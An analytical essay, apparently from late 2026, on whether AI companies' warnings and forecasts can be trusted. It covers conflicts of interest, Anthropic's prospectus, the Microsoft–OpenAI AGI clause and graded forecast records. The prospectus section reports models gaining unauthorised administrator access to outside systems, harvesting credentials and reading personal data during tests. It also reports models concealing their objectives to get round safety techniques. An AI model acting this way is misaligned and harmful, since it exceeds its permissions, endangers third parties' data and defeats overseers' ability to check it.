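Alexander's second premise rests on what Amodei said before he had anything to sell. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not then work in technology, took part in a discussion of the risk from superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the subject. The published record is 62 pages long. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped to make AI organisations cooperate on safety. Alexander also quotes a New Yorker account of Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei brought in that year to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a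 coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body, and recalled that Brockman kept returning to how to raise money and how to win.

This is Alexander's best evidence, and it weakens the hype and capture stories as explanations of Amodei. Nine years before his September plan, Amodei was proposing something close to it, when Anthropic did not exist and could not have benefited. The evidence does much less to counter those explanations for the other executives. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, he told an interviewer that he did not think people would go extinct. Hong notes that Altman went from arguing that regulation would hinder AI companies to supporting Amodei's calls. New evidence may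 have changed his mind each time, but his record cannot show, as Amodei's can, that his belief came before his interest.

Events since September give the third premise some support. The warnings annoyed the White House, brought a lawsuit and coincided with a fall in AI shares, which are poor results for a marketing campaign. But they did not stop people from buying Anthropic's shares. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion when it began trading on 19 November, and that its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day. Nobody knows what the shares would have fetched without the warnings, so the sale does not show that the warnings helped, only that Anthropic could issue them and still raise a large sum. People also sometimes adopt foolish plans, so the foolishness of a plan is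 never strong evidence that nobody adopted it.

### How a sincere belief can still follow the money

Alexander is probably right that there is no plot. But a conflict of interest can distort what the public hears without one, because companies, investors and journalists choose which sincere people to hire, fund and quote.

The formula for the survey also applies to hiring. Suppose that 10% of AI researchers expect AGI within five years, and that these believers are 20 times as likely as their colleagues to join or found an AI developer. About 69% of the researchers at these companies will then be believers, even if none of them has lied or changed their mind. An outsider who polls the companies will find the belief about seven times as common as it is in the whole field. Investors select in a similar way when they back the founder with the most exciting sincere forecast, and so do editors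 when they choose whom to interview.

Sincerity in 2013 therefore does not protect against this effect, because the effect comes from selecting people for what they sincerely believe. The same selection happens outside the companies. Charities that work on AI risk hire people who worry about it, and Nvidia is unlikely to employ people who want the world to buy fewer chips.

Interest can also shape how people act on a sincere belief. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discusses this in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the view that staff who think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and say so publicly. Alexander opposes SURA and wants to keep open a fallback in which the more careful companies build powerful AI as fast as they can and use their lead to make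 it safe. Buterin argues that this is equivalent to the cruder wish to dominate the technology, because both lead to the conclusion that "we are the good guys" and should therefore accelerate.

Alexander's fallback may still be the right policy. If less careful companies will build the technology anyway, a lead for careful ones could be very valuable. But a belief needs more checking when acting on it is profitable than when it would mean stopping, and the people who hold the profitable belief are badly placed to check it.

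### Essays and the prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that includes the risks to its business, and buyers can sue if the document is false or leaves out something important. Essays carry much less legal risk, and The State of AI argued that a prospectus is therefore a better guide than an essay to what a company's managers believe. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would handle extinction in a prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) answered that question on 26 October.

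The risk section took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages by Ortutay's count, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, more than four times the 15,600 in Meta's. But the risk section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400 words, so length alone is weak evidence of danger.

The company's own text is more informative, especially when compared with what Amodei had been saying elsewhere. Mowshowitz's close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), provides part of the comparison.

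| Subject | Amodei's essay and public remarks | Anthropic's prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | A 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Loss of control | Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents might be able to seize the internet | Models could act "independently and at scale without human intervention" |
| AI that improves AI | The main reason to slow down | The core of the business plan, without which rivals would win |
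| Slowing down | The industry must do it | Anthropic will admit evaluators alone, but will slow only with the rest of the industry |

The prospectus and the essay agree on slowing down, since the essay had also committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. They differ on extinction, because the quoted warnings in the prospectus are conditional and carry no probability, while Amodei gives a number that would alarm most shareholders. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. The lawyers may instead have preferred not to defend a number that nobody can calculate. Either way, investors can learn more from Amodei's interviews about how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

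Liability gives a company's lawyers good reason to list every danger, however unlikely, because shareholders may sue over one that was left out, but hardly anyone sues over one that never arrived. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission review such filings and send the companies comments, but the Commission does not vouch for the contents. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Commission has not ruled on the document's accuracy, and that it is a crime to say otherwise.

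The prospectus is most informative about events that have already happened. Mills reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, gathered more credentials, changed settings and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Nolan adds that, according to the filing, Anthropic's models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The filing says the company's ability to measure their alignment, meaning how well their aims match its intentions, "may decline as a result". This admission is against the company's interest, so it deserves more weight than statements about what could happen.

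The document also shows how strong the commercial pressure is. Mills puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, and some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. A company with those bills loses a great deal if AI disappoints, or if a slowdown lasts long enough to shrink its sales. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that stock analysts will complain if OpenAI releases a better chatbot while Anthropic is being careful. The founders have some protection because, according to Mowshowitz, a special class of share lets them largely control the company. Shareholders will therefore find it hard to remove Amodei for being too cautious or too reckless.

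### Shares, silence and resignations

Employees have conflicts of interest too. Developers pay them partly in shares, so a researcher who publicly doubts the company's future or calls its product dangerous may reduce her own savings. Now that Anthropic is publicly traded, its employees can see this effect in the daily share price. Someone with 50,000 shares held about $4.9 million of stock at the close of the first day of trading, and would lose about $490,000 if a warning lowered the price by 10%.

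Contracts can add to the pressure. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Alexander writes that the refusal could have cost him $2 million in equity. After press reports that May, OpenAI dropped the clauses and said it would not take back shares that former staff had already earned. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether former staff who stayed quiet were satisfied or had signed. Kokotajlo later founded a non-profit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

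Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon's resignation in September probably cost Coxon millions of dollars in Anthropic equity. According to The State of AI, Coxon had joined the company only that year, attracted by its reputation for safety, and described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. His account is more useful than an accusation of bad faith would have been, because it fits the idea that good intentions give way under competition. According to *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei published his essay four days later.

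David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's job makes the complaint more serious, because outsiders judge OpenAI's models partly by those reports. Still, a complaint about culture is hard to check from outside, and it is not a claim that any particular report was wrong.

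Giving up a fortune is strong evidence that someone believes what they say, but no evidence that they can forecast. Public resignations are also a skewed sample, since a researcher who leaves because she thinks the talk of extinction is overblown has no reason to call a reporter, and probably wouldn't make the news if she did. Samrat X and Sharma suggest a position that fits this evidence, which is that AI company bosses may be trying to fool people and AI may still be dangerous.

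### The contract that depended on AGI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. For several years, their agreement provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a financial interest in declaring AGI early and Microsoft an interest in denying it.

The definition of AGI mattered a great deal, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it through the public record. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In December 2024, The Information reported that a private agreement from the previous year used a financial test instead, which was whether OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

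In October 2025 the two companies signed a new deal under which an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). This was sound in principle, because a company should not certify a claim from which it would profit, but the announcement did not say who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. OpenAI would still pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel agreed that AGI had arrived. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032 regardless.

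That arrangement appears to have ended. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed. Two months later they amended the deal again, and Microsoft (2026) announced that the revenue payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement did not mention the panel. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read that phrase as the end of the clause. Neither company has explained what became of the panel, but its decisions would no longer affect the payments.

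The amendment removed a reason for OpenAI to announce AGI too early, which makes any future announcement a little more believable. It also removed the only arrangement under which outside experts would have ruled on a leading developer's claim to have built AGI, so nobody will have the job of checking such a claim by OpenAI. Billions of dollars would have depended on the experts' ruling.

### What Exxon's scientists knew

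The best-measured case of a company knowing one thing and saying another comes from the oil industry. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared the projections that the company's scientists recorded in internal documents and scientific papers between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade.

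The company expressed more doubt about climate change in public than in private. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes, published in 2017, found that 80% of the internal documents acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, while only 12% of the company's paid opinion pieces in the New York Times did so and 81% expressed doubt. ExxonMobil has rejected the accusation that it misled anyone.

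Exxon knew about climate change and its technical work was accurate, so someone who checked only its expertise would have had good reason to trust the company on climate. But what it said in newspapers did not match what its scientists had found. A similar gap could open at AI companies between the staff who run the tests and the executives who describe the future. An AI company might privately expect more danger than it admits, as Exxon did, or less progress than it advertises.

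The comparison has limits. Exxon's public statements served one simple interest, while an AI company has reasons both to alarm the public and to reassure it. Researchers also looked into Exxon because they already suspected it, so the case shows that such a gap can exist but not how common it is. Anyone who distrusted Exxon could also read projections by academic and government scientists, which matched the company's within the margin of uncertainty. Outsiders who want to know how fast AI is speeding up research inside OpenAI have no equivalent source. Even with that public science available for comparison, Exxon's internal record became public only in 2015, when journalists uncovered it, 38 years after the earliest projection in the study.

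## How developers' forecasts have compared with independent ones

Researchers could grade the forecasts of Exxon's scientists against decades of temperature readings. AI developers' most important forecasts are their dates for AGI, which mostly fall between 2027 and 2030, so nobody can grade them yet. But executives, academics and hobbyists also made smaller forecasts about 2025 and 2026, and enough of these can now be checked to partly test the third premise, that developers' forecasts have been more accurate than other people's.

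### The Brier score

For yes-or-no questions, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the probability someone gave, p, and the outcome, o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and anyone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 60%, and it does not happen, they score 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.6² = 0.36, so the more confident forecaster's penalty is more than twice as large.

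The squaring gives forecasters a reason to state what they really believe. If the true chance of the event is q, someone who says p can expect an average score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

and this is lowest when p equals q. If q is 60%, the forecaster who says 60% can expect 0.24 and the one who says 90% can expect 0.33. Yet the one who says 90% will get the better score whenever the event happens, which is six times in ten. It takes many questions to tell skill from boldness.

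The forecasters also have to answer the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that on one large set, superforecasters averaged 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, now an old model, averaged 0.101. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusual accuracy, mostly on geopolitical questions.

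Many AI forecasts are numbers or dates. Graders usually compare the outcome with the median, the value the forecaster thinks is as likely to be too high as too low. Executives rarely say whether a date is their median, their most likely year or the earliest they can imagine.

### A tournament that ended before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eighty superforecasters and 89 experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with incentives to argue persuasively and forecast accurately. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* grades the 38 questions that have since come due, including AI questions whose results surprised almost everyone.

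| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

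On the Olympiad question, those probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters were about as accurate as the experts and much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, where they expected too much progress. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable power to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

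Superforecasters' assumptions about spending explain some of their error on AI. According to a comparison by Rose Hadshar and the institute, the median superforecaster expected the most expensive AI experiment of 2024 to use $35 million of computing, and their forecasts implied that this spending would grow by only 6% to 11% a year until 2050. One team thought costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for years, and others expected companies to cut spending. Epoch AI, using research that appeared after the tournament, estimated that a large training run cost $60 million in 2023 and expected growth of 34% to 91% a year.

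A developer's staff could have corrected the forecasters immediately, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, during the tournament, but did not release it until the following March. The forecasters could also have corrected themselves, because they had seen the historical trend in spending but decided it would not continue. No team of developers took part, so the results cannot be used to compare developers with other forecasters. They do show that a good forecasting record on other subjects was not enough for forecasting AI.

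### Outsiders who followed the trend lines

A much less credentialed group made better forecasts. Around the turn of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year, and Epoch AI later reviewed the answers of 421 respondents. Most were fairly junior people with some experience of AI, whom the site had found through X and its newsletter. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

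| Measure | Starting level | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
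| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The survey respondents' forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but they were much worse at predicting outcomes outside the benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey had given them an outdated starting figure, and they expected far more public concern than there was.

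The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts had Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show that the respondents were poor forecasters, and the outcomes depended partly on what OpenAI chose to announce.

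Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 forecast the year's scores very slightly better than those who expected them sooner. Forecasting next December's scores is evidently a different skill from predicting when AGI will arrive, or at least success at the first has not yet shown who is good at the second. Likewise, a company that correctly predicts its next model has not shown that it knows what 2030 will look like.

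### The expert panel and the mathematicians' problem

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a more ambitious exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public every month, so that graders can follow the same people for three years. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the experts included 76 people from the AI industry, 20 of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

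This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether working in the industry changes a forecast. The institute compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, two groups at a time on each question. It found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%, while chance alone would produce about 5%. So industry staff, as a group, did not expect faster progress than economists did. The result is weaker because three-quarters of the industry group worked outside the five leading companies. The comparison also doesn't show whose forecasts were right.

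*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave as its main message that the panel's forecasts "fall far short of the warnings from AI lab leaders". In its most quoted figure, the institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any human software engineer. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the question had asked what share of panellists would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, and the institute corrected its wording. Someone could answer 23% to that question while being almost certain that most panellists would choose a slower scenario.

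In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer who had joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed its early forecasts and others in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it too. His own forecasts were more aggressive than most, but he had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists expected models to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability, on METR's measure, by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

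Todd says he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one because progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody could tell in early 2025 whether it would stay fast. The new trend held. He also admits that he mistakenly expected a score to rise only from 10% to 12%, when a score that doubles at a steady rate goes from 10% to 20% in the same time it took to go from 2% to 4%.

AI researchers made the largest error. In the December 2024 survey that Alexander cited on extinction risk, their median date for AI solving a major open mathematics problem was about 2054. The examples included the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several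 years. If the proof holds, it came 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median date. LEAP's experts had given a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

AI researchers had made better forecasts before. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the forecasts of 352 researchers surveyed in 2016 and found that they had placed six milestones too early and six too late, with only one outside their 90% range. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in October 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for AGI moved from 2061 to 2047 between the two surveys, and leaves open whether that reflects learning or the field's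 old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

Aidan McLau took the opposite view from the researchers. *2025 in AI predictions* records that McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.36, the same as that of the less confident forecaster in the example above. A researcher who expected the event in 2054 and gave it a 1% chance for 2025 would have scored a much better 0.0001. Yet if the September 2026 proof holds, McLau was wrong by nine months and the researcher by decades. A yes-or-no score with a single deadline doesn't reflect that difference, so a fair comparison needs several deadlines for the same event.

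### AI 2027

The best-known independent forecast is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. In the story, AI first speeds up AI research, then automates it, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In one of the two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before publication. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, a co-author, explains that the team treated 2027 as one of the most likely years, not as a median estimate. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by the time they published.

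The team put numbers in the scenario so that people could grade it, and graded it themselves in February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. SWE-Bench scores were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a forecast of 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. By September 2026 revenue was well ahead, since Todd notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

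Lifland and Kokotajlo's team graded its own predictions, and the result depended on the averaging method. Averaging within categories of prediction put progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging over individual predictions put it at 75% to 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the method that gave the lower figures and published the spreadsheet so others could disagree. Even if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. They expected slower growth in computing power and put the transition about a year later.

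Kokotajlo had done something similar in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, in an essay called *What 2026 Looks Like*. It described chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while they reason, and the arrival of AI assistants. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who disagree with him about nearly all of AI's consequences, called those technical predictions "eerily accurate" and his predictions about social effects mostly wrong. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, lists the predictions that failed, including a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* has begun to show the same weakness. It predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by the middle of 2026, but they still compete.

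Other public scorecards show the same split between technology and politics. The State of AI Report's *Predictions*, run by investors, grades 69 of its yearly forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, and finds that it has been better on technology and its builders than on governments and dealmakers. In January 2026 the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) forecast dates for ten milestones, and in August it found that they were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. It had given AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got a perfect score on the whole paper. It had also given about a 20% chance that an AI would plan a wedding for 100 guests by itself, and none had.

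These forecasters had no current access to any developer's unreleased models. On the evidence so far, people who took public trend lines seriously have forecast the technology about as well as anyone.

### What became of the executives' forecasts

Executives have rarely given probabilities, but some of their statements include dates. Most of these appear in *Introducing LEAP*, which compared them with its own panel's forecasts.

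| Speaker and date | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Disputed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI probably during President Trump's second term | Due by January 2029 |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Missed |
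| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | Due within months |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | Due by May 2030 |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI in five to ten years, possibly the lower end | Since shortened to two to three years |

Musk's forecast is the clearest failure. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) compares it with a post of 31 August 2026 in which Musk wrote that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The two claims differ slightly, but his predicted date slipped by two years in the 28 months between them. After each one, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply.

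In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. He did not say whose code he meant. If he meant the world's, the forecast had failed by September 2025. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that AI wrote more than 80% of its own code. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that the company passed 90% after 18 months, three to six times as long as he had forecast. Google DeepMind's share was still a little over 75%.

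He was wrong about the date but right about something that sounded absurd to many people at the time. In the same answer, he also predicted that programmers would still specify the design and judge whether it was secure, which matches developers' own accounts of how their engineers now work.

Altman's forecast about agents joining the workforce shows how much a grade depends on the grader. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as a miss. But Lifland and Kokotajlo count their own similar prediction as fairly accurate, since Anthropic's coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025. Altman was right if joining the workforce means that programmers pay for agents and use them all day.

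Anthropic submitted its forecast of Nobel-level AI to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as formal advice, which makes it more consequential than a remark on a stage. The period it covers ends within weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive appears to have moved the date already, because in June 2026 he wrote that such AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two, or until mid-2027 to mid-2028. He had earlier told the Council on Foreign Relations that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident it would exist within two to four years. That forecast gave a probability and a time frame, so it can be given a Brier score. He will score between 0.49 and 0.64 if no such AI exists by March 2029, and between 0.04 and 0.09 if it does.

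The executives' forecasts about jobs have little support so far. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), and reaching 10% would take roughly another 10 million unemployed people. Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, and because he said "could", a low rate even then would not strictly refute him. Musk agreed in August 2025 with a user who wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. LEAP's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% on the existing trend. That implies noticeable harm, but far less than either man suggested. Todd credits most forecasters, including himself, with expecting no large effect on employment by now.

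Unlike the other leaders, Hassabis, the most cautious head of a leading developer, has moved his forecast earlier in response to events. If AGI arrives by 2029, his August 2025 forecast will have been slightly too late, an error in the same direction as the superforecasters'.

### The leaders and the people who called it hype

Todd concluded that the company leaders had been too optimistic, "and only a little". He suggests that when they say something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to 18 months. Amodei's 90% forecast falls at the far end of that range if one counts only Anthropic's code.

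Defenders of the leaders can make a stronger case. Amodei forecast three to six months and it took 18 at his own company, so he was off by a factor of three to six. AI researchers expected a major mathematics problem to take about 29 years and it seems to have taken less than two, which would put them off by a factor of about 17. People who dismissed the leaders' talk as marketing did no better. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the sort of progress in mathematics that followed, and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". A legislator who planned around Amodei's timetable in early 2025 would have been less surprised by 2026 than one who planned around the median researcher's.

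In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews explains why he was wrong about AI. He had assumed that if the technology were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint statements, and insurers and banks would be preparing for a shock. Because they weren't, he took the worriers for a small, eccentric community. He now thinks those institutions were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in trying.

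Sceptics have sometimes been right too. At the start of 2025, Marcus predicted that by the end of the year no single system would solve more than four of the hard tasks on a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI. *2025 in AI predictions* judged him correct. He was also right to doubt Musk's forecast for 2025. Marcus tends to be right when he doubts that AI will soon do everything, but wrong when he doubts that it will soon do one particular hard thing.

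AI developers' leaders have forecast better than the people who dismissed them and better than most experts. To deserve deference on their record, developers would also have to beat the independent forecasters who took the trend seriously, and there is no sign that they have. *AI 2027* was too early by roughly the same margin as the developers, or less. It also made many more checkable predictions and has a published grade for accuracy.

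### How far the scores can be trusted

The choice of which forecasts to grade can determine how accurate developers appear. AI Forecast Ledger, an unsigned website, logs the "loudest" public predictions about AI and finds that one of the five settled so far came true. The misses include the code and workforce forecasts, Musk's date for 2025 and a claim by Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Todd looked at much the same group of people and found them nearly right. Loud forecasts attract attention because they are extreme, so a list of them will contain a higher share of failures than a list of everything the same people said. Equally, anyone who mainly remembers the predictions that came true will overrate the leaders' accuracy.

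Vague wording makes this worse, because a forecast cannot be given a Brier score when readers disagree about what it predicted. In a discussion of an earlier article by Todd, *The case for AGI by 2030*, readers argued over two statements Amodei made 18 months apart. One was about an AI that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and the other was about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". One reader thought the statements were consistent. Another agreed that they did not obviously conflict but thought Amodei had probably been too optimistic in the past.

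The benchmark results are also less numerous than they look. Epoch AI found that scores on its five benchmarks are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because all of them reflect one underlying level of capability. If n questions have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent questions. With five benchmarks and a correlation of, say, 0.8, that comes to 1.2. A forecaster who did well on all five in 2025 may have got one thing right, which is how fast AI in general would improve that year.

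A forecaster who always predicts fast progress will look accurate whenever progress speeds up. Suppose she had said every year since 2020 that the length of the tasks AI can do would double every four months. While the real doubling time was seven months, she would have been badly wrong, predicting a 64-fold rise over two years when the true figure was 11-fold. Once the doubling time fell to four months, she would have beaten nearly every panel without changing her forecast. Most of the scored forecasts about AI come from 2025 and 2026, when the pace was fast, so we can't use them to tell her apart from someone who saw the acceleration coming.

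A better test is whether forecasters can tell which developments will come quickly and which slowly. The AI Digest respondents could not do this reliably. In the same year, they overestimated progress on SWE-Bench and underestimated it on Cybench. Company leaders have predicted the order of events fairly well, putting coding first, but they have so far predicted much faster change in employment and broader human abilities than has occurred. One would expect this from people who know their products better than they know the economy.

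Todd's rule of tripling the leaders' timelines looks like a reasonable correction for forecasters who profit from their forecasts, but it is less useful for longer forecasts. Tripling six months gives 18, which is useful. Anthropic forecast Nobel-level AI about two years ahead, and tripling that gives a range from now until about the beginning of 2031, which includes nearly every date that anyone at the frontier has proposed. Under the same rule, Musk's forecast wouldn't count as wrong until the spring of 2029.

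Forecasts of extinction cannot be corrected in this way. If a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI destroys humanity and it does not, the score is 0.06, compared with 0.01 for someone who gave 10%. That difference is small and rests on a single event, and, as with Huang's claim about 2030, no one could score the forecasts if humanity were extinct. Scoring therefore cannot test Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% or the view that the danger is negligible.

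The organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped to get round this by identifying people who were good at short-run forecasts and looking at their long-run ones. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100, including the risk from AI. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so an executive's record of forecasting benchmarks is no reason to believe or dismiss their warnings of catastrophe. The next tournament questions come due in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

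## What makes an outside evaluator or forecaster independent

Independent forecasters have done about as well as developers on questions whose outcomes are now known. The case for deferring to developers therefore depends on what they can see inside their own companies, and on the premise that nobody without their interests could be given the same knowledge. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside organisations into their offices to examine models and internal records. If those organisations are independent and can see enough, the premise is false.

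### Five parts of independence

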